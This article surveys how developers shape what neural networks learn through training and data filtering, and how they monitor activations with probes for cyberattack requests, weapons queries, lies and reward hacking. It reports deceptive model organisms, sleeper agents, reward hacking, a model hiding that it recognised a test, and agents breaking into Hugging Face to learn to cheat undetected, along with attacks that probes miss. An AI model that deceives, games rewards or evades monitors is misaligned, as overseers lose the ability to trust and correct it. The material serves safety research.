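# Shaping what neural networks learn during training, compared with monitoring their internal representations

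## What does it mean to shape what a network learns, or to monitor what it represents?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose an architecture, a body of data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well by that measure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". During training, the network comes to represent concepts that its developers never listed, such as the gender of a job applicant or the harmfulness of a request.

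Developers who worry about what a network learns can *shape* it by intervening in training so that it acquires or uses different concepts. Or they can train it as usual and *monitor* it by reading its internal activity for signs of unwanted behaviour.

### How training changes a network

Training needs a loss, a formula that turns the network's errors on a batch of examples into a single number. For every weight, an algorithm called backpropagation works out a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Training then moves each weight a small step downhill,

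w ← w − η · (∂L/∂w),

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope for the weight w, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02. The procedure repeats this on batch after batch. A weight moves only because the move lowers the loss.

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first trains on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training that comes after. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect exemplary answers and train the model on them with the same next-token loss, which makes each token of an answer more likely given the tokens before it. Preference training works on whole answers, using data that pairs each prompt with one answer a judge chose and one the judge rejected,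 but doesn't record the reason for the choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, measures how much more probable each answer has become than it was under a saved reference model, and the gradient widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from examples. A scoring system gives each answer a number called the reward, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a second network fitted to human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code. Either way, the reward only approximates what the developers want, and the model may learn to get a high reward in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. To limit how far training changes the model, developers often add a KL penalty, which keeps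 its output probabilities close to those of a reference model.

### Why the training signal leaves the concepts open

Suppose the training photographs for a bird classifier show waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. A network can sort them by bird or by background with much the same loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built such a dataset, Waterbirds, by combining bird photographs with new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had fitted the training images perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the training loss didn't reveal the problem. A second network, trained on the loss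 of whichever group was doing worst, got 76.9% in its worst group, but its average was 97.4%, so average accuracy barely distinguished the two.

The general name for this is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour a shortcut. For instance, one skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so one would expect every well-trained copy to rely on them.

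Models from an underspecified training pipeline can score about the same on a test and still behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to, changing only the random seeds. All 100 models had accuracies between 0.960 and 0.965, but the seed affected how much they relied on gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

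Language models that learn to reason have the same problem. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a model can lower its loss on some examples by matching keywords or a template, just as it would by genuine inference, and the usual checks for bad data miss these examples because their labels are often correct. In reinforcement learning, a model that passes its benchmark by reading the unit tests may earn the same reward as one that solves the task, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for reading and altering the internals of networks, and they want to use those internals to specify what the labels or rewards leave open. They run one trial on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always agree, so the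 labels give no basis for choosing between them.

### Reading a concept from activations

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands. A single number seldom matches a single concept, and it may respond to several that look unrelated to a human. A common explanation is that networks pack more concepts into the space than it has dimensions. Directions in the space match concepts better than single numbers do. A *concept direction* is a direction along which a concept such as "harmful" varies, and the simplest way to find one is the *difference of means*.

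Take a layer with just two numbers. Two harmful requests produce the activations (5, 4) and (7, 6), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The harmful average is (6, 5) and the harmless average is (2, 2), so the difference of means is (4, 3). Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.8, 0.6). To score a new activation, multiply the matching numbers and add. A fifth request with the activation (4, 5) scores

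0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2.

On the same scale, the harmful average is 7.8, the harmless average is 2.8, and the midpoint is 5.3. The fifth request falls just on the harmful side of the midpoint.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them and adding a constant. Researchers fit it to classify labelled examples accurately, which can produce a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose a model has two activations, and harmfulness changes only the first, while the length of a request raises or lowers both by the same amount. The most accurate probe subtracts the second activation from the first, because that cancels the effect of length. The difference of means points along the first activation alone, provided that harmful and harmless requests have the same mix of lengths. The probe therefore detects harmfulness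 better, but a developer who wants to change how the model uses harmfulness needs the direction in which harmfulness moves the activations. Fel and colleagues prefer the difference of means for that purpose.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the harmful requests score 6.4 and 9.2 and the harmless ones 2.6 and 3.0. Both harmful requests score above both harmless ones, so the AUROC is 1. If the first harmful request had scored 2.8, only three of the four comparisons would be correct, and the AUROC would be 0.75. A serious test uses examples that were not used to find the direction. Very crude detectors can do well on this measure. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally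 until a trigger appears in its prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a difference of means from pairs of texts in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. That direction picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

Both methods require someone to name the concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network that splits each activation into features from a large dictionary, with few of them active at once. In its standard form it trains to minimise

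‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where h is the activation, z lists the strengths of the features, ĥ is the activation rebuilt from them, and λ sets the price of using them. Researchers then collect the inputs on which a feature is strongest and can often give it a label. The labels need some care. Features may duplicate or absorb one another, and the premise that concepts lie along straight lines is, in Barez and colleagues' assessment, a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

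### Encoding a concept, relying on it, expressing it

An accurate probe shows that a network *encodes* a concept, but later layers may ignore that information. Probes can even recover linguistic properties that a model's task never required, which *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites as a reason for a stricter test. To find out whether a model *relies* on a concept, researchers remove the concept and check whether the model's decisions change. In the simplest version, they subtract from each activation its component along the probe's direction and run the rest of the network on the result. This test can also mislead, because the network may reach the same decision using another copy of the information, and an imprecise removal may also remove related concepts.

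*Expression* is how much a concept shows up in the model's outputs or its activations. Fel and colleagues use the word for both.

A résumé screener may well represent an applicant's gender, since a name or a pronoun reveals it. The developers want the score to stay the same when only the gender changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models in this role. In simple tests, an instruction against discrimination was enough to prevent bias. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates. The models' written reasoning still sounded neutral, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

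Karvonen and Marks took open models and found race and gender directions by a scaled difference of means. While the model ran, they moved each activation along those directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, without changing any weights. (In the two-dimensional example, without the scaling, this moves (4, 5) to (3.28, 4.46), which scores exactly 5.3.) The gaps in interview rates always fell below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, which is good evidence that the decisions had depended on those directions. General ability, measured by a broad test of knowledge, fell by under 0.5% for two of the model families and by between 1% and 3.7% for Gemma-3.

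An assistant must recognise harm in order to refuse dangerous requests, so it has to encode harmfulness and rely on it. Its developers want to keep harmful content out of its answers, but a rule that removed the concept altogether could also remove the refusals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal distinctly. Their summary post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, reports that a model may refuse an instruction that its activations mark as harmless. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle, so a monitor built on the refusal direction would detect harm poorly.

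### The two strategies, and the case for intentional design

A developer who shapes a model can try to change what it expresses or what it relies on, by changing the data, the loss, the reward or the design of the network. A developer who monitors a model leaves training alone and acts on what a detector reports. The main attraction of monitoring is that training has put no pressure on the model to evade the detector. But detecting an unwanted concept does not remove it from the model or stop the model from using it.

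Shaping, if it works, deals with the fault earlier, but it also changes the activations that a monitor reads. Training can produce *representation drift*, a change in how the network encodes a concept. The *original probe*, fitted before the intervention and reused unchanged, may then misread the new model. A low reading could mean that the network no longer encodes the concept or that it encodes it differently. A *refitted probe*, which is a new probe fitted on the changed model, helps to tell these apart. The choice between shaping and monitoring therefore depends partly on which controls behaviour better for the resources it requires, and partly on whether internal readings remain trustworthy after a developer has trained on them.

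Tom McGrath of Goodfire argued for shaping in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. He objected that developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again, but cannot steer training while it runs. He proposed *intentional design*, in which developers would use interpretability tools to see what the model is about to learn from each training example, and then decide what it should learn.

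McGrath's example is a text that does basic maths in the speech of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. McGrath takes the gradient at the model's activations and computes its inner product with each feature of a sparse autoencoder (multiply matching numbers and add). He weights the result by how active the feature is and averages over the text. This gives a list of labelled features that the update would affect. The list includes pirate speech and incidental features such as "transitional phrases beginning with So" and encouraging language. Ordinary training can only apply all of these changes or none. McGrath wants a developer to be able to complain about the pirate talk in plain English and have the model learn only the maths. He also imagines a language model making such choices for every example, guided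 by a written constitution.

McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. His principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent. He writes that algorithms for selective learning exist and names several published methods as inspirations. The essay demonstrates the diagnosis, but it does not set out an algorithm for the pirate case or present a model that learned the maths without the accent.

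McGrath also grants that ordinary methods, such as preference training on pairs of pirate and plain solutions, would solve this toy problem. He claims that intentional design has the advantage of needing no extra data and working on each example inside the training loop. That would matter most in reinforcement learning, where the model generates the text during training and nobody can read it beforehand to guess what it will teach. Critics doubt that the tools would keep working under such use. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* summarises their warning that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

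## How well does monitoring work when the model is not trained on the readings?

The critics' warning about optimisation pressure does not apply to a detector that developers keep out of training. Google has put such detectors into its Gemini models to screen users' requests, and Anthropic has tried one on its live traffic. Detectors work fairly well for this task because an expert can usually decide from the text alone whether a request is harmful. They do much worse at identifying lies, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, which is hard to check.

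### Building a monitor

Google DeepMind wanted to detect when users of its language model Gemini 2.5 Flash were asking for help with a cyberattack. Training a model to refuse such requests is not reliable enough, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads the model's activations as it processes the prompt.

First, security experts collected labelled examples of short attack requests and of harmless questions that look like attacks, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Without those harmless questions, a probe could do well in training just by detecting the topic of computer security. Easier harmless examples came from ordinary user traffic, with personal details removed.

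Then they ran every prompt through Gemini and saved each token's activations at one middle layer. (Other teams try many layers and keep the best, or use all of them.) A simple probe scores each token by a weighted sum of its activations plus a constant. Fitting adjusts the probe's weights and constant, but not Gemini's own weights, so that attack prompts tend to score above zero and harmless ones below it.

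This gives one score per token, but the monitor needs one score per prompt. Averaging all the scores fails on long prompts. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a ten-token attack request. Each token of the request scores 5 and every other token scores −1, so the average is −0.94 and the prompt passes. Taking the highest score catches the attack, but a single stray token scoring 5 would also raise an alarm on a harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues settled on a probe that averages the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. The attack still scores 5, while a window containing the stray token scores (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4. Their actual probe also learns how much weight to give each token in the window.

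The monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose this threshold by minimising a weighted average of the error rates on prompts they had not used to fit the probe. The weights were 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. The weights reflect a judgement about which errors matter most. Someone more worried about attacks would choose a lower threshold, and the same probe would then catch more attacks but also flag more innocent users.

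For the final test, the researchers deliberately used data unlike the training data. Some prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens, although the probes had been trained on short prompts. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers also prompted to classify the requests itself.

| | Probe that averages all tokens | Attention probe (learns how much each token counts) | Probe with ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
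|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
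| Missed: attacks disguised in a story | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Changing how a probe combines its scores greatly improved its performance on long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the problem of monitoring them, but was 22 times as expensive. Other kinds of unfamiliar data remained difficult. The probe with ten-token windows missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns and over two fifths of those disguised in a story.

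The paper reports that its best probes are comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. "Comparable" is fairer than the paper's statement elsewhere that its best probe outperformed all the language models, because in its table of results both Gemini models had a lower weighted error than any probe trained only on short prompts.

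### False alarms and running costs

Even with an error rate of about 1%, a monitor can raise more false alarms than true ones, because its target is often much rarer than 1%. Suppose a monitor reviews a million responses, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are bad. If it catches 95% of the bad responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, it produces 950 true alarms, 9,990 false ones and 50 misses. Only 8.7% of the alarms are true, so a company that blocked every flagged response would block more than ten harmless ones for each bad one. The AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it measures how often a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, which does not depend on how rare bad cases are.

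The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens every response and a second monitor that uses more compute checks only the responses the first one flags. Suppose the second monitor clears 95% of the false alarms above and keeps 95% of the true alarms. About 500 false alarms and 900 true alarms remain, and the second monitor examines only 1.1% of the responses. This arithmetic is optimistic if the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

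Anthropic built a cascade to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is a probe that reads every layer of the model. Probes that read fewer layers performed worse.

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway. But each training label applies to a whole exchange between user and model. A harmful exchange may open with harmless sentences, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving them low scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore smoothed the scores over 16 tokens and gave the loss at each position t the weight

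exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s),

where z_t is the smoothed score at that position and the sum runs over all positions s. If one position scores −3 and another scores 2, their weights are 0.007 and 0.993. The harmless opening then hardly counts. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the penalty on any mistaken high score. That suits a system in which a single alarm cuts off the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier they made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did.

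A probe needs little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate language model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In the full system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. Their final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination beat either part alone. The probe seems to pick up on something different from the Haiku classifier, since its scores agreed less closely with that classifier's than a second language-model classifier's scores did. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed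 on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much computing power as Anthropic's previous safeguard.

False refusals therefore made up at most 0.05% of traffic, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful exchanges got through. The best evidence on that comes from people who spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. The probe was only one part of the system that produced these results.

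Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade in which Gemini 2.5 Flash received only the prompts their probe was uncertain about. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error were wide enough that this ranking could be wrong.

### Detecting lies

Both of those systems look for a harmful topic or request. Researchers also want to detect when a model deceives its users or developers. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt this probe at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, for *Did you lie?* (2026). They trained it on true and false statements of simple fact that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They cut the last five words from each statement and fit the probe on the last five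 remaining tokens. They then averaged the probe's scores over each answer and set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceeded it.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the level that 1% of individual tokens exceeded, instead of 1% of whole answers. When they set it as the paper described, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. This drop means the corrected threshold was stricter, so the original must have produced more than the stated 1% of false alarms.

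The team then built a harder test from 13 *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. All 13 were based on two versions of Qwen, an open Chinese model. One behaves as if it believes the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and picks the feminine verb forms, but it denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

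Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.5. The rebuilt probe scored 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie but 0.52 on the model organisms, even though the team had refitted it to each one. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A developer who suspects a new model of lying would have no verified lies to use in correcting the threshold.

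A second probe did somewhat better. The researchers asked the model, "did you lie in the last message?", and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. This probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on the model organisms. When the team produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, the second probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training had made the lie harder to detect. The first probe stayed near chance even then, so it seems to have had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from training or a prompt.

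A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, beating both probes. But the researchers had kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This gave the language model an advantage it might not have when monitoring a model whose reasoning concealed its beliefs.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies, also found near-chance results in many settings. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors often fail to transfer from one type of lie to another, particularly if the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. It adds that linear probes may fail when a statement is negated.

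Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the tests. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has learned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. In either case it isn't lying, and a probe that detects no lie is correct. The successes are also in doubt, because the models in those tests may not have been lying either.

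A probe can also learn the wrong concept from good labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that truth is correlated with other properties in the usual training data. A model that tells the truth is usually also following its instructions, so a probe might detect obedience instead. To separate the two, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. In a second test the false answer was the more likely one, and in a third the model played a character who believed it. All eight earlier probes they tried failed at least one of the three tests.

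von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a simple linear probe to elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three. That is encouraging, since it suggests that better examples can fix part of the problem without a more complicated probe. But they had to think of the confusion before they could test for it.

### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking is in some ways easier to monitor for than lying, because developers can often find out afterwards whether a model solved the task or cheated. Detecting it is also urgent. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while trying to learn how to cheat on an evaluation without being caught. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites the incident and reports a clear internal signal during reward hacking. The company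 built probes that detect the signal and presents them as a way to catch reward hacking in real time and at scale.

Goodfire sells such tools, so it matters whether other groups also find a usable signal in activations. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) at the Technical University of Berlin also detected reward hacking from activations while a model was still writing, as described in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. Their detector worked on three open models, including versions fine-tuned on data mixtures that were new to it.

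Goodfire's title uses the word "know", which implies more than a probe can show. The model may rely on the signal when it cheats, or the signal may reflect something else about the situation, such as a badly written test. A monitor can work in either case as long as the signal and the cheating keep occurring together. The difference matters when developers move the monitor to a new model or kind of task, where one may occur without the other.

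A small experiment on the forum LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, found that a probe added little when a program could verify cheating from the output. The hacks that emerged in reinforcement learning tended to be lazy and obvious, while the subtle ones, for which a probe would be most useful, almost never appeared. Probes are likely to be more useful where no such check exists, but labelled examples are also hardest to get there. If the model goes on training, its representations can also drift away from those the monitor was built on. However, in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), detectors that stayed fixed during reinforcement learning still flagged nearly all of a set of known hacks afterwards.

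### Readers that describe activations in words

A probe can only detect what it was fitted to detect. Researchers have therefore built tools that describe activations in ordinary language. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator feeds it activations and asks, for example, what the other model is hiding. In one early demonstration, researchers used an oracle to recover the secret words of models trained to give clues to a word without saying it.

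*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes another kind of reader, which consists of two language models trained together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. This needs no labels, and the descriptions become more informative with training. For example, they mention a user's occupation when the model being read could infer it from the conversation. But nothing in the training directly requires a description to be true.

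In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give reason for caution about how well such readers would work on a fault that nobody had planted. They made 61 model organisms from two small open models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If the readers measured only the strength of the quirk, they should have done about equally well on all the models that shared it.

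How often activation oracles led to the right quirk varied with how the quirk had been trained into the model. The average was 41.1%, but it was only 10.8% for models in which Szablewski and colleagues had built the quirks into the original preference training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. For another 96 models, trained to imitate the answers of quirky ones, it was 16.3%. Three other methods of reading the models also gave widely varying results, and a training method that hid one quirk well did not always hide another. The reading methods mostly did better when they could compare the model with a version of it without the quirk, which developers of a new model often don't have.

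These models had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a preference for Italian food is very different from deception. The study also did not test the kind of probes that Google and Anthropic use. Still, many of the encouraging results on detecting hidden behaviour come from model organisms that researchers made in the easiest way. The AUROC above 0.99 for sleeper agents also came from a model organism.

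### What laboratories do with the readings

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, investigators used natural language autoencoders to help diagnose worrying behaviour. The descriptions also pointed to cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present these findings as case studies and support them with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. The investigators used the readings as leads, which they then had to confirm with other evidence.

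Anthropic's traffic filter relies much more on its probe. For the roughly 94.5% of exchanges that the probe does not pass on, its score is the only one. The company can do this because it can measure the probe's mistakes on thousands of labelled attacks. It has no comparable collection of real cases in which a capable model hid its goals.

Cooney and colleagues still think it plausible that lie detectors will become one auditing tool among several, useful even if they only detect something that correlates with lying. They consider it far out of reach for a detector to support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. An argument that the model is safe could rest on such a claim. On GLM 5.1, a large open model, the best detector that read a single layer achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.91,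 and that was for lies the model had been told to tell.

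## Can the choice of training data determine which concepts are learned?

The most direct way to shape a model is to change its training data. Developers can delete text before training begins, or make some examples count for more than others. Most experiments so far have tried to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. This is easier to check than whether a model uses the right concepts, because researchers can test it with questions about those facts.

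### Removing documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that know little about biological weapons. They focused on open models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. Developers usually add safeguards to such a model after it has learned the dangerous material, and a few hundred steps of further training can undo them. O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a model material it had never learned would be harder than undoing these safeguards.

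The filter used by O'Brien and colleagues has two stages. First, a program checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in. The rest, 8.42% of the main training data, go to a classifier meant to separate risky biology from harmless text that uses the same words. A stricter version skips the classifier and deletes every document with two or more of the terms. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without these filters.

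The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

| | No filter | Strict filter | Two-stage filter |
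|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, all options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 35.25% |
| Risky biology, answers rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25.74% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.37% |

When the models rated each answer separately, both filters lowered scores to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. However, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing on that version, so there was little knowledge for the filters to remove. General ability hardly changed.

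The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of risky biology, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of risky biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good text to train on.

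Filtering did not stop models from doing well on questions about biological threats when the user supplied a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking did, which is a reason to use both methods, but no combination worked when an attacker trained the model further and also supplied the passage.

The team also tried adding false documents about biology, hoping that this would protect better than filtering alone. Further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with the subject, which made the answers easier to guess.

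### Removing tokens

A model can learn from a few words in a long document. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English web pages, a few of which quoted French, and the model picked up basic French. A filter that removes whole documents would have to delete those pages or leave the French in.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. To find medical tokens, they took about 600 sparse autoencoder features whose labels mentioned medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule is meant to catch all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". They then trained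 a small classifier on these token labels, because running the sparse autoencoder over the whole training set would have taken too much compute.

They used the classifier in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens, but its errors in predicting them don't count toward the training loss. In *removal*, a blank marker also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them.

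The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology and no worse in other subjects.

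Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text the largest models needed to reach the unfiltered model's level. Token removal required 13 times as much text as RMU, a method for making a trained model forget, while document filtering required 1.5 times as much as RMU.

The filtered models still had a concept of medicine, though. A probe could tell medical tokens from others using their activations almost as well as it could using an unfiltered model's, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Probes did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were distinguishing words they had been trained on from words they had not.

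The token-removal model could still learn to refuse medical questions. When the researchers trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, the token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

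Filtering has worked less well on behaviour than on facts. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on scientific facts because they are precise and come from a few documents, whereas a model needs no specific knowledge to be abusive.

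### Mislabelled text and dual-use knowledge

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold so that the filter deletes more text. A large enough model can still learn most harmless subjects from what remains, but the more aggressive filters made Rathi and Radford's models worse at everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large, well-trained models benefit even from data of nominally poor quality, so deleting text that looks worthless can also make a model worse.

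More capable models may also need less text to learn the same thing. They can sometimes infer a fact from pieces scattered across many documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way from harmless documents that passed a filter.

Even with a perfect classifier, developers would still have to decide what to delete, because the same knowledge may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version trained further on the removed material. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Further training on those genomes can improve some of the model's risky abilities. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of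 Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the filter's effect is hard to judge.

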